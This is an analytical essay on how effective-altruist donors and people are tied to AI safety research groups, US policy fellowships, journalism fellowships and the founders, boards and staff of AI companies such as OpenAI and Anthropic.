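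The collapse of FTX offered a partial test of whether the movement depended on money. A large donor disappeared within days, and a movement that existed only because of the money ought to have shrunk. Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who studies the AI safety community, recalls in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that she asked her colleagues at the time why their work would still matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. Instead, the community grew. This growth is hard to interpret because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and many people who had never heard of the Future Fund began to worry about AI. SFF and Open Philanthropy also kept giving. The episode shows that the field could survive the loss of one major donor, but not that it could have developed without any.

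### From a student group to a job

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton in the online journal First Monday, opens by describing how a hypothetical computer science student enters the field. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Later the student notices that the same community influences how industry, universities, the media and policymakers think about AI.

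The route into AI safety work often has several steps, and philanthropy can pay for most of them. A student might get a small grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to spend a summer learning machine learning. They could then join MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers and received $245,000 from Open Philanthropy in April 2023. Next, they might take a job at a non-profit such as Redwood Research, which has received money from Open Philanthropy and SFF, and later move to a company or a government. 80,000 Hours advertises jobs at every stage. Ahmed noticed that its listings had come to include Microsoft and the British government as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

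A route like this can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 640 students who are convinced that AI is dangerous join campus groups, along with 640 who are not. At each of three later stages, half of the convinced continue but only a quarter of the unconvinced do. That leaves 80 convinced people and 10 unconvinced, so eight in nine of the field's new professionals think AI is dangerous, although the students were evenly divided. An outsider who took this near-unanimity as the verdict of experts would be misled.

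Most professions recruit in a similar way. Oncology attracts people who think cancer matters, and this does little harm because clinical trials show which treatments work. AI safety has fewer such tests. Researchers do not agree on how to measure progress in alignment, according to Ahmed in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), a summary of a Stanford meeting at which she spoke.

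The First Monday study calls the field an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. It examines four places where the group does this: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, which is based on close observation of how a group behaves. According to Valenzuela and Harding, Ahmed considers research the most important of the four and prize competitions the least important. Forums let members build on one another's ideas very quickly. Moderators of the Alignment Forum decide who is expert enough to post, so it partly takes the place of a journal. Forecasts help recruit people, especially when AI advances faster than the forecasters expected.

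The study gives good reasons to believe that EA shaped the institutions of AI safety, and it calls ideas from EA, longtermism and existential risk "foundational" to the field. It is less useful for estimating how many people in the field have ties to EA. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that the team began its search for people doing AI safety work by looking at the FTX Future Fund. The team also looked early on at 80,000 Hours. A search that starts with an EA donor and an EA careers service will find many people with links to EA, and is more likely to miss researchers who worry about AI but never applied for the money or used the website.

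The study also deliberately describes one community in depth and does not compare it with others, such as the researchers who study bias and discrimination in AI. Those researchers have their own conferences, favourite texts and donors. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell which of the practices are peculiar to AI safety. Ahmed suggested at Stanford that the bias researchers might learn from AI safety's skill at building a community.

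The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors reviewed one another's work, so the journal's review was not neutral either. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, explained to Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found many of the issue's papers too negative or too sweeping. He thought computer science discouraged criticism of its own community. He may be right, but reviewers from inside AI safety would have been more likely to catch unfair descriptions of their field.

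Ahmed is openly critical of the movement, though she calls most of the people she has interviewed very earnest. Some interviewees do not regard themselves as effective altruists or believe in longtermism. She has also met people in EA-branded clothing who said they did not really identify with EA and just liked the community. Similarly, some LessWrong respondents answered "sorta" when asked whether they belonged to EA.

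Some people sympathetic to AI safety share part of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, and so escaped academia's burdens but perhaps gave up some of its strengths. As a remedy, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes requiring researchers to publish the materials behind their claims and disclose what happened when others tried to break their results, so that outsiders could check the work without trusting the people who did it.

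### Research groups, evaluators and universities

Financial ties are easiest to document in the non-profit research groups, since donors list their grants. Redwood Research, which studies how to stop AI systems from acting against their operators, depended on EA money from the beginning. METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, started as the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit. SFF gave that team $325,000 in 2023.

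An evaluator's donors can influence what it measures more easily than what it finds. If METR reports that a model completed a task, another laboratory with access to the model and the task can try to repeat the result. A test that nobody ran because no donor was interested is harder to notice. Critics therefore have a reasonable complaint if all the money goes to looking for dangers and none to testing whether ordinary safeguards already prevent them, because that would distort the overall picture even if every published number were correct.

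The Future Fund's $250,000 grant to AI Impacts, a small research group, supported a survey that asks machine-learning researchers when AI will outperform people. The choice of question probably reflected EA's interests, but the answers came from researchers in the wider field, many of whom had no connection with EA.

Taking money from funders linked to effective altruism does not make a group part of the movement. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $2.6 million to EleutherAI, a collective best known for building language models that anyone can download, to research how such models work internally. Many groups also have several kinds of donor. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its main supporters included Coefficient Giving and SFF but also Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive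 Eric Schmidt and his wife. Critics who call FAR.AI EA-funded are correct but leave out part of its income.

Universities receive large grants too. In 2021 Open Philanthropy promised $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It also put $5 million into a $20 million National Science Foundation programme on safe AI systems. Ahmed has cited funds of this size as an example of how the movement's money reaches traditional institutions, though the National Science Foundation supplied most of the money for its programme.

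Some professors used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of teaching for a term. Ahmed says they saw it as an ordinary grant and did not ask what ideological project lay behind it. She finds this worrying because money can redirect research without the researcher noticing. But a professor who has never looked into longtermism is unlikely to have become a longtermist because of the grant. A count of ties to EA can include such professors as evidence that EA influenced the choice of research topics, but not as evidence of what they believe.

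### Congress, government institutes and RAND

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article charged that the network was pushing an "AI apocalypse" to the top of the agenda, drawing attention away from other problems, and that this could benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Open Philanthropy had, for example, made an early grant to OpenAI.

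The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit whose first funder was Open Philanthropy. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year placements. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes its purpose in much more ordinary terms than Politico did. Congress had been slow to understand social media and the gig economy, and Horizon wanted to supply staff who understood the next technology. Most of its fellows specialised in AI or biotechnology, and one in space. Scientific societies have paid for congressional advisers since the 1970s, before EA existed.

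Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. His objection would apply even if the fellows thought AI was harmless and no one had behaved badly. A fellow who hopes for another job in the same network has a reason not to annoy its main donor, even if the donor never asks for anything.

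Lazzaro (2023) went further, writing in a Fortune summary of Politico's findings that Open Philanthropy was wielding its influence "covertly". That seems too strong, since Horizon publishes a list of its fellows and its first funder is publicly known. But a lobbyist or voter dealing with a senator's office would not necessarily know that an outside group was paying the person they spoke to.

It is harder to establish what the fellows changed. Politico reported that they were already involved in negotiations, but that does not show whose arguments prevailed. A dozen fellows are few among the thousands of people Congress employs, though a single AI specialist could matter a great deal in an office that has no other. Researchers could compare the bills and hearings of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that did not. But senators who already worried about AI would have been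 more likely to ask for a fellow, which could explain some of any difference.

The placements seem to start careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that recommends Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. The figure makes the programme look somewhat more effective than it is, since people apply because they want such careers. Metcalf, the editor of the First Monday issue, estimated in 2024 that EA and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Divided among fewer than 20 fellows, that would be more than $500,000 each. Politico reported "more than a dozen" fellows, so if the estimate is right, it probably covers many other people and costs.

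Politico's second charge, in 2023, was that the network served the big AI companies, because strict rules might keep smaller rivals out. Stretton complained that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress. Two years later, critics close to the industry were instead accusing similar people of trying to stifle it. A salary from an EA donor was compatible with both accusations, so it is weak evidence of which policies a fellow would support.

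RAND, a think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s, has personal as well as institutional ties to the movement. Jason Matheny, who became its chief executive in 2022, had forwarded Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 and asked for something more rigorous. The Washington Examiner reports that he once sat on Horizon's advisory board. It also reports that he told a staff meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action expected from the White House the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of that month.

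Matheny's remark is better evidence of influence than a salary or a grant, because he named particular decisions. But he led the organisation and was describing its success to the staff who had done the work. "Informed" could mean that officials adopted a recommendation or that they read a report. Many people also supported export controls on chips because of concerns about China rather than extinction.

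The government institutes that test AI models have a different kind of tie, because taxpayers fund them. Britain's £100 million taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute and in 2024 appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and was well known on LessWrong. His appointment shows a tie at a senior level, but not that the institute's other staff shared his background or that the government would have ignored the subject without him. A government seeking specialists in catastrophic risk from AI in 2024 had to choose from a small field, much of which philanthropists had funded.

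### Newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and pays for them to work at news organisations, which have included Time, Bloomberg, NBC News and the Guardian. Fellows on the 2025 programme take a ten-week course about AI, then spend nine months in a newsroom on a stipend of up to $50,000. SFF gave Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

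These sums are small by the standards of AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had 16 fellows a year when it applied for money to expand in 2026, so their stipends would have cost at most $800,000 a year. It sought another $6.4 million, partly to expand to 20 fellows and double its reporting grants to $800,000. News organizations have so little money that even these sums can matter. The Washington Examiner noted that NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary an outside funder was paying.

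Critics suspect that the donors are buying coverage. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed worries that fellows who already hold AI safety's assumptions may be "laundering that ideology through major media". In reply to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tarbell said it keeps a "strict firewall between our funding and our fellows' editorial output". It added that attempts to discredit its journalists showed why its funding was so important. Even the Washington Examiner accepts that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as everything else their hosts publish.

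A firewall can stop a donor from changing an article, but the choice of fellows and subject comes earlier. Tarbell was open about this in *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, its call for applicants on the EA Forum. It wrote that people interested in reducing risks from advanced AI had neglected journalism as a career, and that it hoped to create a community of journalists who could "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI". This is clearer evidence of the programme's purpose than anything in the donors' accounts, but it does not show that the resulting stories are wrong. A newspaper might use a medical foundation's money to employ a health reporter and publish accurate articles about malaria, although readers would see more about malaria than they otherwise would.

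Readers can allow for this only if they know about the funding. Semafor reported, as quoted by Talking Biz News, that a news organisation quietly added a disclosure to an article about AI risks after it was published. Hosts could easily mention Tarbell at the foot of every fellow's article, which would remove the best-founded part of the complaint.

In May 2026, the New York Post's *Cult-like effective altruism spreads* presented Tarbell as the movement's means of spreading its message. The Post also cited the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who it said has long-standing ties to EA and uses his column to solicit donations. Asking readers to donate to a cause is a different kind of tie from receiving a salary from it.

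The article also cited a statement on Tarbell's website that its donors have no editorial control over the organisation, its fellows or its grantees. *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, by a blogger who supports EA, mocked the idea of a conspiracy and pointed out that the funding was already public. The blogger wrote that some effective altruists pay for journalism about AI because they think AI is important. That is true, and the Post's critics and defenders mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether donors who believe in a danger should pay for news about it. Technology companies, which have the opposite interest, also spend money to influence how the press covers AI.

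## Founders, boards and investors of the AI companies

Some technology companies oppose the movement, but several leading AI companies have founders who worried about AI before starting them, and some found early investors through EA or the circle around LessWrong. Some critics say these ties show that alarm about AI has captured part of the industry. Others accuse the people who feared an AI race of having started it.

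### DeepMind

Shane Legg had known Yudkowsky's circle for years before he co-founded DeepMind. He posted to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001, and argued with him about safety in 2008. In 2010 Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what a human mind can. A year later Legg wrote on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

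In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher Émile Torres, one of EA's harshest critics, describes how DeepMind raised money. Yudkowsky started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006 with Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010. Hassabis then followed Thiel back to his mansion and asked him for money, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn invested the following year.

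Torres concludes that without the summit DeepMind might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". The claim about timing is easier to defend. Hassabis and Legg already wanted to build AGI when they arrived, and the conference gave them access to a rich investor interested in the subject. They might have found another, perhaps a year or two later.

### OpenAI before 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015. That year Altman said that AI would "most likely sort of lead to the end of the world", and wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk has called AI the "biggest existential threat". In 2023 Altman wrote, as quoted in Salon, that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", and might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize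 for it. Torres admits that Altman was partly teasing a man who wanted to shut his company down. Still, heads of AI companies rarely name the person who interested them in the subject, and the remark supports the origin claim better than most evidence about motives.

The largest financial tie dates from 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Karnofsky, who had criticised Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

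Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. During that time, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, more than thirty times Open Philanthropy's grant.

Inside OpenAI, Amodei was already worried about competition. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) quotes a July 2017 podcast in which Amodei hoped that the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety as their number grew. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. He told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to two questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander describes years of office politics between a safety faction under Amodei and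 a business faction under Brockman, and says the business faction usually won. He is sympathetic to Amodei's side but calls Amodei anxious "to the point of paranoia" about releasing OpenAI's work.

### The vote to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors voted for it. Two of the four had clear ties to EA: Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. D'Angelo had no known connection with EA, and the motion would have failed without his vote.

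The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner later gave examples, saying that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. It found that the board's decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

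People in Silicon Valley nevertheless widely believe that the directors acted for EA reasons, and members of the EA Forum still argue about it. One side says that any director has reason to dismiss a chief executive who misleads the board. The other answers that much of the alleged misconduct concerned safety rules, and that within days everyone involved was treating the dispute as a referendum on EA. Both can be right, because the second argument is mainly about how people interpreted the vote. The public evidence establishes that the directors distrusted Altman, but not that they wanted to slow AI down. Two of them may have cared more about candour on safety because of their backgrounds.

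Altman returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Counting board seats in early November 2023 would have overstated EA's power over OpenAI, because the directors who dismissed Altman were unable to keep him out.

### The founders of Anthropic

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic the next month. Dario Amodei's ties to EA go back much further. He was reportedly the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and he wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. On 27 October 2013, when he was a biophysicist with no job in technology, he discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and others. The 62-page transcript, which Alexander links to, is good evidence that Amodei took the danger seriously before he could profit from it, though taking part in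 the discussion does not mean he agreed with MIRI's strategy.

According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), Daniela also lived in the house that her brother shared with Karnofsky, and she married Karnofsky in 2017. Karnofsky now works for Anthropic, which his wife and brother-in-law run. He joined in January 2025 as a "member of technical staff", a title the company gives to many employees. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he would help craft its safety strategy and that Anthropic had not announced the appointment.

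A foundation whose main donor invested early in Anthropic helps fund Vox's Future Perfect section, although Vox says the donor has no editorial input.

### How the founders describe their ties

When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said she was no expert on it and did not identify with the terminology, adding, "My impression is that it's a bit of an outdated term." Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee who was once married to William MacAskill, said that she had met effective altruists there but that EA was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei also says he is not part of EA.

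A contributor to the EA Forum soon called such answers dishonest and published a long list of the company's ties to effective altruism. Askell, for example, was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and many early and senior employees had worked for EA organisations. The contributor did not think the Amodeis had to call themselves effective altruists, but thought they could have said that EA principles motivated many people at the company. Because they had been evasive about something so easy to check, the contributor trusted them less to be honest when more was at stake.

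Readers strongly supported the post, though some of the 88 comments defended the company. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist found the published quotations misleading, but thought a journalist could extract similar ones from anyone's public statements. The employee considered Anthropic far more EA-flavoured than almost any other large company, but far less so than an actual EA organisation, and pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists.

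Another reader found the couple's wedding page from 2017, which said both were "excited about effective altruism". Several people thought it unfair to use a wedding page against anyone. Others replied that they were not criticising her private life, only comparing the page with what she had chosen to tell a reporter.

Daniela Amodei may well have stopped identifying with EA by 2025. Eight years is long enough for someone to change their mind, and the collapse of FTX gave many people a reason to. Her claim to be no expert on EA is harder to accept, because she is married to a co-founder of GiveWell. Her answer is therefore poor evidence about her past ties, just as the wedding page is poor evidence about her present beliefs. Anyone counting effective altruists at the top of AI companies would need to decide whether to go by past ties or present beliefs.

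### Early money

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021. Tallinn led the round and contributed $25 million. Dustin Moskovitz also invested an undisclosed amount. The following year, Bankman-Fried's FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares in Anthropic.

FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the company's Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors. Moskovitz reportedly moved his stake, then worth around $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Tallinn was still among the investors who stood to gain when Anthropic prepared to go public, according to Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

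Anthropic's first round, in 2021, raised $124 million, less than 0.1% of the $141.1 billion the company had raised by June 2026. Much of the rest came from companies with no interest in EA, such as Amazon. But early money can matter out of proportion to its share, because a company needs it to exist.

Tallinn doubts that his investment in Anthropic made much difference. He has argued on LessWrong that well-known AI researchers have no trouble raising money and that venture capitalists would have funded the company if he had not, possibly at a better price. He thinks the founders chose investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to dominate their early strategy. He concedes that having such investors might have helped with recruitment. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing LessWrong contributor, turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval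 of the company or become biased in its favour. Tallinn says the same concern made him hesitate. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe.

That policy could soon move far more money than the movement has ever had for AI safety. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Each holds around 240 million shares, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November 2026. A rough calculation gives

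7 founders × 240 million shares × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion.

That is about 260 times the $431 million that the four main funds had given to AI safety by early 2025. The share price may fall, and the founders can give to causes unrelated to AI. Even so, members of the EA Forum have noticed that the prospect of this money creates a conflict of interest. One wrote that groups hoping for some of it could go easy on Anthropic or be harder on its rivals, and that outsiders would be right to discount their proposals. The influence would then run from the company to the movement, the reverse of what most critics have in mind.

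### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has also given outsiders a formal role in choosing its directors. It designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who would weigh the public's interest alongside that of investors. The Trust holds a special class of stock that carries no right to profits but lets it elect directors. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

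In 2023 the Trust was largely a group of people close to EA. Its first five trustees all had some tie to EA or to AI safety: Christiano; Jason Matheny; Zachary Robinson, who now heads CEA; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity Evidence Action has long received money on GiveWell's recommendation.

By late 2026 that description was out of date. Shah was still chair, and the newer trustees included Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who was appointed in July (NDTV Profit, *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 but later stepped down to run Anthropic's global affairs. His successor had not yet been chosen, which left Shah, Fontaine and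 Bernanke as the trustees. Of the three, only Shah has worked for an EA organisation.

The Trust's power is also more limited than it first appears. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the company states that the directors elected through the Trust's stock will make up a majority of the board. On most other matters a company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains how this affects the seven seats:

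- The Trust elects three directors on its own.
- Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have a majority of the votes.
- The Trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

The Trust can fill three seats without anyone's permission, one short of the four it needs for a majority. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries a great deal about AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. It looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

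The directors mostly come from business. Apart from the Amodeis, they include the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's committee on safety and risk. The Trust nominated Narasimhan. Its trustees have no stake in Anthropic's profits, but the directors they choose can have one, and a company that Narasimhan and his wife own bought about $10 million of Anthropic's shares.

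EA therefore has fewer ties to Anthropic's oversight bodies than it did in 2023. Its ties to the founders have not changed much. The founders have the most power, so the Amodeis' history matters more than the Trust's membership to a claim about who controls the company.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's strongest tie to these communities comes from buying DeepMind, whose founders had been in contact with Yudkowsky's circle. Google's own founders and directors have no comparable history. Meta's ties are even weaker, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for many years, is one of the best-known opponents of the idea that AI threatens human survival.

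Early in 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. The company took on Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which has received funding from Open Philanthropy. But Musk, though he shares the fear of AI, did not follow the usual path through EA organisations, and an adviser has much less power than a founder.

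Many investors are openly hostile to the movement. Vox lists the OpenAI investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan as accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible with little regulation. It places OpenAI, Google and Meta closer to that position than Anthropic is. The claim that AI companies have ties to the movement is well supported for the founders of one leading company and for parts of the early history of two others, but it poorly describes the people who now own and direct the industry as a whole.

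### Did they start the race they feared?

Torres argues that nobody has done more to speed up AI than the people who warn against it. They popularised the idea of AGI, introduced founders to investors, funded some of the companies and went to work for them. Torres finds it plausible that there would be no AGI race without them. An Economist editorial from October 2026, republished by Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, made a similar but milder argument. It said that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the danger would control the technology, but that by creating more laboratories, and so more competition, they "probably accelerated AI's progress".

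The best evidence for this is what Amodei and his colleagues did at OpenAI. He co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic co-wrote a paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. Any rival with enough money could now estimate how much its models would improve if it spent more. Christiano, Amodei and others had also developed a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. This was safety research, but it also made language models far more useful as products.

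The journalist Karen Hao reports that even after GPT-3, Google's head of AI research could not persuade executives to spend much more on language models. They changed their minds after ChatGPT. One critic on LessWrong infers that, because of OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT came out at least a few years earlier than it otherwise would have. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of this critic's claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic.

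Speeding up AI by a few years would be serious if AI is as dangerous as these people believed, but it falls well short of Torres's strongest claim. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in 2017, and computing power was getting cheaper every year. Someone would probably have tried a very large model before long, as Hanson's view of progress would suggest.

The founders answer that AI was coming anyway, so it was better for careful people to be among those building it. Anthropic adds that only a company with one of the most advanced models can find out what is wrong with such models. Vox gives the example that testing the fifth most powerful system would do little to reduce the danger from the most powerful one. A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on advanced systems, people who worry less will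 do the work a little later.

Some at OpenAI also argued that delaying AI development could make it more dangerous. If chips keep improving while researchers wait, a developer could later use all the extra computing power at once, and AI would advance suddenly, with nobody prepared. Altman made this argument and then sought investors for an enormous expansion of chip production, which would have added to the computing power he was worried about.

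The founders' case depends on whether having a careful company in the lead reduces the risk more than bringing dangerous AI forward increases it. Suppose, for example, that each extra year of preparation cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that having a careful company in the lead cuts it by three. Founding the company then makes the world safer only if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than three years. Nobody knows the real size of either effect, and founders have obvious reasons to be optimistic about both.

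The history of the companies also makes the argument less convincing. If the aim was to have someone who feared AI at the frontier, Legg was already there in 2010. OpenAI's founders had to believe they would be more responsible than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders had to believe they would be more responsible than OpenAI. Each group may have been right, but each new company also added a competitor, and a reckless founder could use the same argument to justify starting a company.

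A company's behavior when safety is expensive is better evidence of its commitment to safety than its founders' intentions. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could not understand and control them, citing pressure from competitors. Mowshowitz notes that in its filing Anthropic does not offer to slow down on its own, and says its business will lose to rivals unless AI increasingly helps to build better AI. That is close to the self-improvement Yudkowsky warned about. But Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration barred government contractors from doing business with it. That decision was expensive, but it concerned misuse by people and not the race to build more powerful systems.

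Torres thinks governments should stop listening to the people responsible, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain. The comparison is a good argument against putting them in charge, but it doesn't show that AI is safe, and the charge of recklessness would lose most of its force if AI were harmless. The records from 2011, 2013 and 2015 are evidence against the suspicion that the founders invented the danger to sell their products, because the fears came before the products. The records don't show how well a founder who now has a stake of about $20 billion in the company judges the danger.

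## Staff of the AI companies: what has been counted and what counts as a tie

Nobody knows what share of the people who work at AI companies are effective altruists or rationalists. No company or researcher appears to have published a survey of a random sample of staff, which would be the obvious way to find out. The EA Survey and the LessWrong census can't replace one because they sample members of those communities. If, for example, 5% of the roughly 1,850 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey worked at AI companies, that would be about 90 people, but the survey would not show how many people the companies employed in total. A count by 80,000 Hours of the people it had helped into such jobs would have the same drawback, and would include some who would have found the jobs anyway.

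Partial counts exist, nearly all of them about Anthropic. Critics also make their strongest claims about that company. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls it "basically an EA organization".

### Pledges, a conference and donated shares

The most reliable count comes from the Giving What We Can pledge. The Wall Street Journal found at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among the pledge's nearly 11,500 signatories, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) also describes the 50 as current and former employees. Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, however, includes investors in the 50, in which case fewer than 50 may have worked at Anthropic.

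Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which cites the company's registration statement. The 50 people in the count equal 0.9% of the later figure, though the share of current staff in the count is a little lower because some of the 50 have left. If all 50 had worked there at the end of 2024, they would have made up 5.3% of the company. The share has probably fallen, because the movement had more influence on the early employees and the workforce has since grown more than fivefold.

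Signing the pledge is also an imperfect test of membership. Many effective altruists may never have signed, because a tenth of one's income for life is a lot to promise. If only one in three of those at Anthropic had signed, the 50 signers would mean there were 150 effective altruists there, or about 3% of the present workforce. Some people also signed for reasons unrelated to AI. Dario Amodei signed in 2010, four years before Giving What We Can widened the pledge beyond poverty. That year he explained publicly how he had directed a $10,000 donation to VillageReach, a charity that works on access to vaccines. His signature is good evidence that he was an early effective altruist, but not that he feared AI at the time.

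About one person in 700,000 worldwide has signed the pledge, compared with roughly one in 100 at Anthropic. Signatories are therefore thousands of times more common there than in the general population, though about 99% of the staff are not known to have signed. A fairer comparison would be with other well-paid graduates in San Francisco, but there is no figure for them.

A second count does compare companies. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Anthropic then had somewhere between 940 and 5,300 employees, so between 0.6% and 3.2% of its staff registered. The location favoured Anthropic, which has its headquarters in the city,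 over DeepMind, which is based in London. Three of the registrants were recruiters, who may have come to find candidates. Still, geography alone does not easily explain such a large difference between the companies.

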